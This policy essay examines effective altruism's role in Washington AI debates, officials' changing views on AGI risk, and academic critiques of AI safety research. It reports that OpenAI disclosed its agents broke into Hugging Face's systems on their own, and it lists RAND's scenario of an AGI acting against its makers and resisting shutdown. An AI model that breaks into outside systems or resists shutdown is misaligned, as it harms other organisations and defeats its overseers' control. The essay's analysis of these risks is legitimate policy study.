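*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported on the movement's fellowships in October. Bordelon's December article quoted a biosecurity researcher who called the whole effort "an epic infiltration" and remained anonymous to avoid trouble with funders linked to effective altruism. Hanson complained that the money for AI fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided". He said plenty of people in technology disagreed with the movement but had no funding or organisations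 to make their case. Another anonymous researcher thought repetition was leading people to take existential risk for granted.

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called effective altruism a "cult". She used to describe its members as "white, male, vegans, running marathons, very smart", and had noticed that several went by three initials, like FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried (SBF). Others told *Politico* about a group house in Northwest Washington and a fondness for polyamory. Graves thought the San Francisco Bay Area was "very susceptible to cults".

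This is weak evidence of a cult. Young people in Washington often share houses, and neither initials nor love affairs affect whether AI is dangerous. The movement's narrow membership is a more reasonable concern. Senator Cory Booker, a Black Democrat from New Jersey, took the existential risks seriously but pointed out that AI was already screening people's résumés and that the people working on it did not reflect the diversity of America.

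Connell also made a more serious allegation about the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where she had recently worked and which had received a lot of money from Open Philanthropy. She said her superiors there repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", even at the expense of other topics, to win further grants. A spokesperson for the centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the first grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had never funded it to work on existential risks.

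The reply addresses only part of Connell's criticism. She had complained about catastrophic risks, a much broader category than existential ones, and a centre with a long history in a subject can still drop other work to please a donor. But she was describing conversations inside her former workplace, and *Politico* named nobody else who had heard them.

"Infiltration" suggests that people hid who they were or what they wanted, which doesn't fit a network whose grants and fellowships were public. Hammond thought the movement deserved credit for building a policy network "when it wasn't on anyone's radar". Posard, who was not an admirer of effective altruism, denied that it had captured RAND and told VentureBeat that he would "invite anyone to try to push an ideological agenda" there. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, also rejected the idea that officials were being duped.

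The critics' anonymity is a better sign of the funder's power than anything they said about the habits of the movement's members. Some of them worked for organisations that took the movement's money, and they feared losing it or facing retaliation. *Politico* gave no example of a researcher who had suffered for speaking out. But if specialists in a small field worry about offending its main donor, the donor influences what they say in public, even if it doesn't want to.

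The left-wing magazine Jacobin had nearly the opposite complaint, that effective altruists fitted into Washington too well. Its article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused the movement's think tanks of using their access to the Biden administration to promote a hawkish policy and cast AI as a new arms race. On China, at least, the think tanks were discussing an issue that security officials already cared about.

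### Who was speaking

Most of this testimony comes from a few articles by two reporters. Bordelon spoke to more than half a dozen sceptical researchers, and *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* treats *Politico*'s coverage as a series that he began in late 2023. Apart from politicians, his December article named six critics. Only Connell worked in biosecurity, and none was a serving soldier or intelligence officer. Two others, Hanson and the philosopher Émile Torres, were former effective altruists and are unlikely to have been surprised by the movement's beliefs. The six critics' comments show that some well-informed people disliked what they saw, but not how common that reaction was.

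No survey shows what the national security community thought of effective altruism. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues knew of no earlier public data on the community's views of advanced AI, and their own survey covers the technology, not the movement. They recruited respondents through professional contacts, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

Some security professionals have written warmly about effective altruism, but they had joined the movement themselves. *High Impact Defense*, by a British officer who went on to work in AI security, argues that military people would suit the movement because they are used to making decisions with poor information and putting duty before pay. The officer expects many veterans would "just get it". *U.S. EAs should consider applying to join U.S. diplomacy*, by two former American diplomats, recommends their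 old profession to other members as a way to work on AI, biosecurity and global poverty.

Very few effective altruists seem to have had military or security careers. *Military service as an option to build career capital* was written by a veteran who belonged to an 11-member online group for effective altruists with military backgrounds. A commenter on the British officer's post said the movement had "not been good at bringing in career veterans" and thought that recruiting generals would be "a stretch culturally". Most security officials therefore had no colleague who could explain effective altruism to them before its fellows and grants arrived.

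### Reasons to keep quiet

Some people who feared AGI had also been reluctant to discuss it with governments. Brundage warned readers of his careers guide that they could do more harm than good. Telling officials that AI could give a country a strategic advantage, without saying enough about cooperation, might make an arms race more likely. Exaggeration or poor work might discredit the whole subject. He thought research was generally more useful than advocacy at that stage, because there were few good proposals to advocate.

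This caution lasted into 2023. Before going to Washington, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Several were encouraging, but most were unsure, and one fairly prominent figure asked Orpheus not to go. The vast majority of people Orpheus asked in the field had never spoken to congressional staff. One commenter explained that until recently they had "very few policy asks for government", and another thought they had paid more attention to the executive branch than to Congress.

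Torres remembers things differently, recalling many conversations with people in the movement, more than five years before speaking to *Politico*, about how to get officials to take existential risk seriously. Both recollections could be accurate. People who want influence but have no proposals yet, and who fear doing damage by speaking too early, have good reason to put capable colleagues into useful jobs and wait. Outsiders would then see the jobs before they heard the arguments, which probably made the network look more secretive than it was.

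The fear of discrediting the subject had some basis. By April 2024 Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, was calling licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path". According to the *Politico* report quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he said his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer expected "an army of evil robots". He had also spent months talking to IBM and its allies, so the advocates' style was not the only influence on him.

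Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign by the group ControlAI to warn lawmakers about superintelligence, thinks the caution was a mistake. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that policy organisations worried too much about seeming respectable, when most policymakers had never heard of AGI or the risk of extinction and needed someone to tell them. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one in three of the lawmakers the group met backed its campaign publicly. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than most, but the result is still much better than those who favoured caution would have predicted. Ignorance can't fully explain the surprise, however, because the White House considered the argument in 2016 and decided it could wait.

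## Have security officials come to share the concern?

Some security officials have come to share the concern, at least partly. By 2025 a few people with long careers in American defence were warning publicly that AGI might escape human control, and in 2026 an incident at OpenAI brought the worry to Congress. Most of them still think first about China. Many had left government by the time they spoke, so there is much less evidence about serving officials.

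### Mark Beall's two statements

Mark Beall helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and was its first director of AI policy. In January 2024, when VentureBeat asked him about effective altruism, he was running Gladstone AI, a company that trains government and industry staff and tests AI systems. He said that many national security officials had worked on AI well before "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" arrived in Washington. But he also thought the risks were clear, called the technology industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things reckless, and said the Pentagon had invested heavily in AI safety.

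Sixteen months later, in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to technologists in Washington, Beall (2025) called AGI "perhaps the defining challenge of our era" and said it mattered more than competition with China. He thought America might have only three years to prepare. He described two races, a familiar one with China for economic and military supremacy and a stranger one of "humanity against time", in which people might build something they can't control. He said America had to win the first without causing a disaster in the second.

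The alarm about AGI is much greater than in the 2024 interview, and Beall's account of Washington has changed too. In 2024 he said it was wrong to think officials weren't tracking AI risks. In 2025 he said many people in Washington either didn't know AGI might come soon or discounted the possibility. Both could be true if the Pentagon was watching for failures in the AI it was buying but paying little attention to AGI. That would fit its agenda before ChatGPT. Beall partly blamed technologists who had thought it dangerous to discuss AGI with the government at all. Orpheus had met the same reluctance in 2023.

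Beall still thought like a defence official. He wanted the armed forces to be "twice as lethal at half the cost", stricter limits on China's access to American chips, and plans to deter attacks on AI researchers. But he also wanted the government to fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project and to seek a treaty with China, because nobody knows how to build advanced AI that people can reliably steer. An effective altruist could have written those two proposals. He did not take back his remark about the movement, and did not need to, since he could find it irritating and still agree with it about the danger.

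Beall now handles relations with Congress and the executive branch for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, according to FAS's *Mark Beall, Jr*. In 2025 he testified to the House committee on competition with China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that committee member Jill Tokuda took from his testimony that superintelligence was one of the country's largest existential threats. Another member, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Peter Wildeford, who had complained in 2013 about the prestige of existential risk among effective altruists, drew three problems from the hearing: competition with China, loss of control and mass unemployment.

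Beall doesn't always lead with the risk of extinction. An article on Rep. Min's official website describes another meeting with lawmakers, at which Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". According to the article, Beall warned that America could lose its competitive edge.

### RAND's five problems

RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd treated AGI as a subject for ordinary defence planning in a paper published in February 2025, and Mitre summarised it for a Senate subcommittee the next month. He asked the senators to imagine a lab announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) then sets out what might go wrong.

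| Problem | What could happen | Who would do the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A country suddenly gains a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to hit back | A state |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes how armed forces fight, and the countries that adopt it best gain power over the rest | States |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI guides untrained people through the steps of making dangerous weapons | Individuals or small groups |
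| Artificial entities | An AGI acts on its own, against its makers' intentions, and may resist being turned off | The AGI |
| Instability | Countries racing for AGI misjudge one another and start a war | States |

Mitre did not rank the five problems, but the AI itself does the harm in only one of them, which is the danger effective altruists fear most. For the point about an AGI resisting shutdown, Mitre cited Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, and no one from the movement. In the last problem, a war could begin before anyone has built AGI, because governments would act on what they believed their rivals could do.

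In July 2025 Matan Chorev and Predd took the case for planning to *Foreign Affairs* with *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025). They wanted national security leaders to prepare for AGI whether or not those leaders expected it, since it could arrive within the decade and require a response. Chorev and Predd recalled how the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had each wrecked a president's plans. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst that might follow.

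This approach avoids the question that had divided Washington in 2023, of how likely the danger is. Planners can instead ask what the government would do in a crisis, and RAND runs exercises to find out. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants advise a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. But governments can't rehearse every conceivable disaster, so somebody still has to decide that this one is likely enough to rehearse.

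RAND's later proposals vary widely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making America's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter enemies' AI weapons, rather than trying to win the race to AGI or slow it. In September 2026 RAND published a longer strategy for superintelligence. According to a summary by Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, in his newsletter *Import AI 473*, its purpose is to secure America's geopolitical advantage and to "ensure humanity's survival with agency". The options range from American dominance to a verified global halt. If everything else fails, the government would build hardened settlements where some people might survive.

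The strategy recommends spending money now to keep these options open, because nobody knows how close the danger is or whether countries can restrain themselves. Clark thinks the government is in practice following only one of them, acceleration. Even so, 18 months after listing loss of control as one of five problems, RAND made human survival part of a strategy's stated purpose.

### China first

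Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, came close to the movement's view of when AGI might arrive, but not to its view of what to do about it. In the summer of 2025 he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he had made policy on the assumption that transformative AI was a "distinct possibility" within a couple of years. He ranked it with the most urgent security issues. He divided its risks and opportunities into security, economic, social and existential questions, and preferred to work on the first three because the existential questions were "too imponderable at the moment".

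When the host, Nathan Labenz, said he took existential risk more seriously than that, Sullivan objected that he took it seriously too. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by AI safety forecasters in which AI soon begins to improve itself very rapidly, shared it widely, and phoned people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists found it entirely credible and others less so. Sullivan thought that working on concrete problems, such as AI-assisted hacking, would prepare the government for the larger ones. Labenz pointed out that this would depend on having enough time. If *AI 2027* is right, officials could still be working on the smaller problems when the largest one arrives.

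Brad Carson, a former congressman and Under Secretary of the Army who now runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts more weight on restraint. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed him for The Trajectory's *Brad Carson*, describes him as concerned with responsibility and understanding, and with the possibility that fear could become a strategic weakness. Faggella had thought people might expect someone with Carson's background to see AGI as an arms race to win at any cost.

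Helen Toner had a much less encouraging view of Washington as a whole. She helped found CSET, a think tank started with Open Philanthropy's money, and was leading it when she spoke to Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. She saw "very little agreement" among governments about what AGI is, whether anyone could build it soon, or whether that would be bad, and she called the AI safety community's beliefs "relatively insular". CSET had spent six years advising the government on AI, so she had no obvious reason to understate how far the concern had spread.

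Toner also doubted that America and China were clearly racing towards AGI. A race ends when someone wins, which would be true of AI if the first system able to improve itself gave its owner a permanent lead. If AI instead spreads gradually through many uses, the two countries will go on competing for years and neither needs to take desperate risks to be a month ahead.

She also thought Beall's treaty was a remote prospect. The two governments were barely talking, and American diplomats remembered a 2015 agreement in which China promised to stop stealing companies' secrets. She said the consensus was that the theft resumed within months. The United States sent some of its best technical people to the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, while China sent specialists in dealing with Americans.

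The focus on China reflects a moral difference as well as a strategic one. In *The Strategist's Dilemma* (2026), another RAND paper, Beba Cibralic borrows a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it, whoever the victim is, but a president also has duties to Americans that come with the office. Effective altruism starts from the first kind of reason. Cibralic thinks both kinds are legitimate, but that leaders may favour their own citizens only after ruling out strategies that risk catastrophic and irreversible harm to anyone.

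Suppose a crash programme would make America more likely to lead in AI, but also more likely to lose control of it. On Cibralic's view, if the danger were grave enough, the government couldn't justify the programme just by weighing the lead against the danger. Much security writing starts with a different question. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sets aside whether or when AGI will arrive and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

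Some effective altruists think that treating AGI mainly as a contest with China is dangerous. They think an American push for dominance would give China more reason to race, and that governments could treat particular dangers, such as the unrestricted release of very capable models, as security threats without treating every Chinese advance as one. These critics add that better technology seldom decides limited wars, as America found in Afghanistan. That comparison is weak, because a superintelligence might make victory far easier than it was there. The worry about provoking China is stronger, and RAND's list includes it under instability.

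### After the OpenAI incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had, on their own, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Officials in Washington were already nervous because Anthropic had revealed in April that an unreleased model could find serious flaws in widely used software. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that revelation prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry.

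Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu had been noncommittal in 2023 when a campaigner urged him to restrict open models. His bill as written still leaves them out, partly because a company can't fix a model that people have already downloaded.

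Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day. He was the Republican who said in 2024 that his colleagues no longer expected an army of evil robots. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that by late August a Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill.

Senators from both parties responded. On 10 September the Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that week to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a regulator wrote safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) attributes the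 inquiries to growing concern that AI could escape human control, but notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have repeatedly failed in Congress.

At the end of the month, Hawley held a hearing on "Rogue AI", which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Hawley suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems do. The senators had come to fear losing control of AI, but they still feared losing to China. They disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

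On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. More people signed later. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories said that competition prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

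Most of this activity came from legislators and companies. The executive branch acted more narrowly, meeting with AI companies to discuss how to review their models' hacking abilities under Trump's voluntary June order, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

### Persuasion, money or progress?

Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges that the movement made a "premeditated effort" to use the incident and the letter to win support for a slowdown. The article appeared in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to effective altruism. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, does have ties to the movement, having spoken at an EA Global conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy. The evidence linking his colleague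 Steven Adler to the movement is much weaker, consisting of a former employer and a political donation.

Wang also describes Lieu's bill as a direct response to the incident, which is probably wrong. The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Unless Lieu heard about the break-in privately, something else prompted the bill, and the incident gave him a good moment to introduce it. People who had worried about AI for years, some of them effective altruists, may likewise have been ready when the news came. But that doesn't explain why Hawley and Sanders, who agree on little else, both took up the subject within a week.

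The best evidence that AI's progress caused the shift in officials' views is that they had heard the argument in 2016 and put it aside. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, recall that a decade ago few people expected AGI in their lifetimes, whereas policymakers now have to consider that AI could soon match humans at nearly all work of economic or military importance. Sullivan predicted in 2025 that Congress would act only after AI had visible effects in the world, and that demonstrations for lawmakers wouldn't be enough. A year later Congress behaved much as he had predicted, at least in introducing bills.

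Persuasion also mattered. Sullivan said that demonstrations of AI early in his time at the White House had made an impression on him, and *AI 2027* clearly held his attention. Beall's 2025 speech is full of borrowed terms. He used "info hazard", Bostrom's term for true information that can do harm, and "pivotal acts", Yudkowsky's term for drastic steps to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. He also mentioned "Moloch", which Scott Alexander popularized among rationalists as a name for ruinous competition. He may have chosen these terms only to suit his audience, but using them suggests he had some exposure to these writers' ideas.

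The effect of funding is hardest to judge. It can't easily explain why Beall accepted AI risk in 2024, since he told VentureBeat that Gladstone had taken no philanthropic money. It also didn't bring RAND its main writers on AGI, Predd and Mitre. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which hosted a talk on the five problems, Predd had worked at RAND since 2006 and Mitre had spent over a decade at the Defense Department. If Open Philanthropy had dictated their conclusions, they would probably have emphasized loss of control more. But its grants to RAND may well have influenced how many people there studied AGI, and nobody can say what RAND would have published without them.

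China offers a rough comparison. Its leaders could see the same technology improving, yet in 2025 Toner saw little sign that they expected AGI soon. This suggests that progress alone doesn't convince a government, and that it helps to have people nearby who explain what the progress might mean. But China's models were behind America's at the time, and its government differs from America's in many ways besides its exposure to effective altruists.

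Officials' own explanations may not settle the matter either. The Department of War now attacks effective altruism by name, so anyone there who learned to worry about AGI from an effective altruist has good reason not to mention it.

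## What do academic critics say, and does the evidence bear them out?

Academics have had less reason than officials to be discreet about effective altruism. Since 2023 they have accused people who fear AGI of judging their own claims, inheriting ideas from eugenicists, distracting the public from harms AI already causes, and defining safety too narrowly to cover most of those harms. Other researchers have since tested some of these charges by counting papers and running experiments.

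### A closed community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, studied the research culture of AI safety. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in 2024 in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. They describe people in AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined four ways the group recruits people and forms its beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

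Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models. The student also reads safety research posted to the same forums, so the student's worry, career and evidence all come from one community.

The danger is circular reasoning. Someone who believes a forecast of early AGI may win a prize for work that assumes the forecast is right, and the next recruit may take that work as further evidence for it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, and FTX's Future Fund probably made it easier in 2022, when it paid for many of the community's organisations and research projects.

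Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called the field a "near-monoculture" in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). Campos and Schiff attribute this partly to the rationalists, who shaped the field when it was tiny and who value inconvenient truths and explicit calculation.

The community has a fair excuse for working outside academia. When it started, no university taught AI safety, so funders backed people without the usual credentials, and researchers posted their work without formal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. Members of the community also argue with one another a good deal. Some think Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI sped up a dangerous technology, and others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. Lightcone Infrastructure,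 the organisation behind LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes because of serious doubts about whether it had done more good or harm. But these arguments are about how to respond to AGI. They rarely test the belief that AGI is dangerous, because people who doubt it seldom join a community devoted to preventing the danger.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for outside checks in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Navaie coded this small sample alone, and the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28%. The study also had no comparison group, and Navaie thinks mainstream AI research has little independent verification either, so the problem may have more to do with computer science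 than with effective altruism.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a much larger study, followed in November. It used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro are severe critics of AI safety, but their figures are partial evidence against the charge that it is closed. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and 97% of them appeared at mainstream conferences, whose reviewers come from the whole field of AI.

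Those reviewers see much less of the work closest to the movement's fears. Of 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons, or restraining an AI that might be working against its users. Research on supervising very capable systems and on the theory of AI agents also bears on AGI, but including it raises the total to only 178, or 8%. Ahmed's criticism therefore fits the argument about AGI better than it fits most safety research.

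### Eugenics and the "TESCREAL" argument

The same issue of *First Monday* included a more hostile paper, by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, about why people want to build AGI. Gebru is an AI researcher who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and Torres is the former effective altruist who spoke to *Politico*. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that people will settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

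Gebru and Torres ask how AGI became such a dominant goal when researchers could instead build systems for particular tasks. They answer that the TESCREAL ideologies made AGI look like a route to utopia. They trace these ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their account, transhumanists turned from controlling reproduction to technology but kept the eugenicists' ideas about intelligence.

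DAIR, Gebru's research institute, says in its summary *The TESCREAL Bundle* that racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It adds that the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the movement evade accountability. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to give up on AGI and work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

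Some of this history is accurate. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading figure in Britain's Eugenics Society, and the first two institutes to work on AGI risk had close ties to transhumanism. But effective altruism grew out of concern about poverty and became linked to these movements later.

Even proof that the fear of AGI grew out of eugenics wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, and researchers now use both to expose racial bias in software. An idea's origins matter when the argument for it still relies on a eugenic assumption. The case for fearing AGI rests on how hard a capable machine would be to control, and doesn't require ranking human beings by intelligence. Longtermism is more open to the criticism, because comparing possible futures involves judging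 which lives would be better, and that judgment could rest on a eugenic assumption, though a critic would still have to find one in a particular argument.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives. Yet both assume that AI will greatly influence the future and that humanity's descendants could spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all, although some effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Globaia, which has summarised the paper for a general audience, adds the same caution.

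The label also hides an important disagreement about how fast AI should be developed. Torres has written that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true, but many effective altruists want to slow AI down, while effective accelerationists want to speed it up. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres close to Yudkowsky on this issue.

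Whether prejudice is widespread among people building AGI is a separate question. Answering it requires evidence of what those people think and do now, which the history of eugenics can't provide.

### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They thought the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulating the industry. Critics who say that existential risk crowds out everything else can cite Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that year that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

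In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) uses a rule from safety engineering to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, but its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price thinks an acceptable risk of extinction from AI would be lower than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which is roughly one in 10 million. *Nature*'s editors could not have known that the danger was anywhere near that small. This is a good answer to people who want the subject dropped, but it is less help to a legislator who has time for one bill and must decide how much attention each danger deserves.

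Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument. The argument holds that talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that don't exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They found little support for the argument. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

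Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, and a few examples of legislation can't settle the matter. Swoboda and colleagues are too quick to dismiss the idea that talk of existential risk brought in investment. They see no evidence for it and credit ChatGPT with the boom. But years before ChatGPT, people who feared AGI had helped DeepMind find its first investor and given money to OpenAI, though both companies were trying to build AGI.

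The evidence about the public is better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed their answers.

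| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
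| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

The correction accounts for the number of tests, since Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses and a few would look true by chance. Only one result suggests distraction, a drop in how important participants considered present harms, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in that experiment also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

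The experiments tested the effect of a few minutes' reading, and participants could rate both dangers highly. A committee, by contrast, has limited time to divide between subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

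Silva and Oduro's counts of papers at academic conferences allow a rough test of whether safety has drawn researchers away from ethics. If it had, ethics papers should have become scarcer, but they rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or from 4.6% of accepted papers to 6.0%. Safety overtook ethics only because it grew faster. The gap in 2025 was wider at mainstream conferences, where safety made up 6.4% of papers and ethics 4.2%. Ethics might also have grown more without the competition. Silva and Oduro believe that safety has overshadowed ethics, but their figures show no decline in ethics papers.

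The effect on funding is harder to trace. Effective altruists choose among very different problems, so the money they spend on AGI would probably have gone to pandemics or malaria otherwise, not to research on biased algorithms.

Talk of extinction may also hold too little public attention to distract many people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to picture. Their message tests suggested that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If that is right, campaigners who fear AGI would help their own cause by talking about present harms.

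### How narrow is AI safety?

If AI safety means any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, work on biased hiring software counts. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealing but point out that it conflicts with how people in the field often talk.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that equating AI safety with existential risk may drive away engineers who don't share the worry, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions against safety measures in general. To see what safety research covers, they searched two academic databases in November 2023, followed up references from influential papers, and reviewed 383 papers. Of the eight kinds of risk they found, the papers most often addressed errors caused by noisy or unusual data and least often addressed undesirable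 behaviour by the AI itself, which includes resisting correction.

This result depends heavily on the search. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", which pick up a lot of ordinary engineering. They acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of AGI takes place. Their review shows that many people make AI safer without starting from a concern about extinction, but it doesn't show that effective altruists have a broad idea of safety.

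Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped the co-authorships. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group. The figure would have been about 50% if researchers had chosen co-authors at random.

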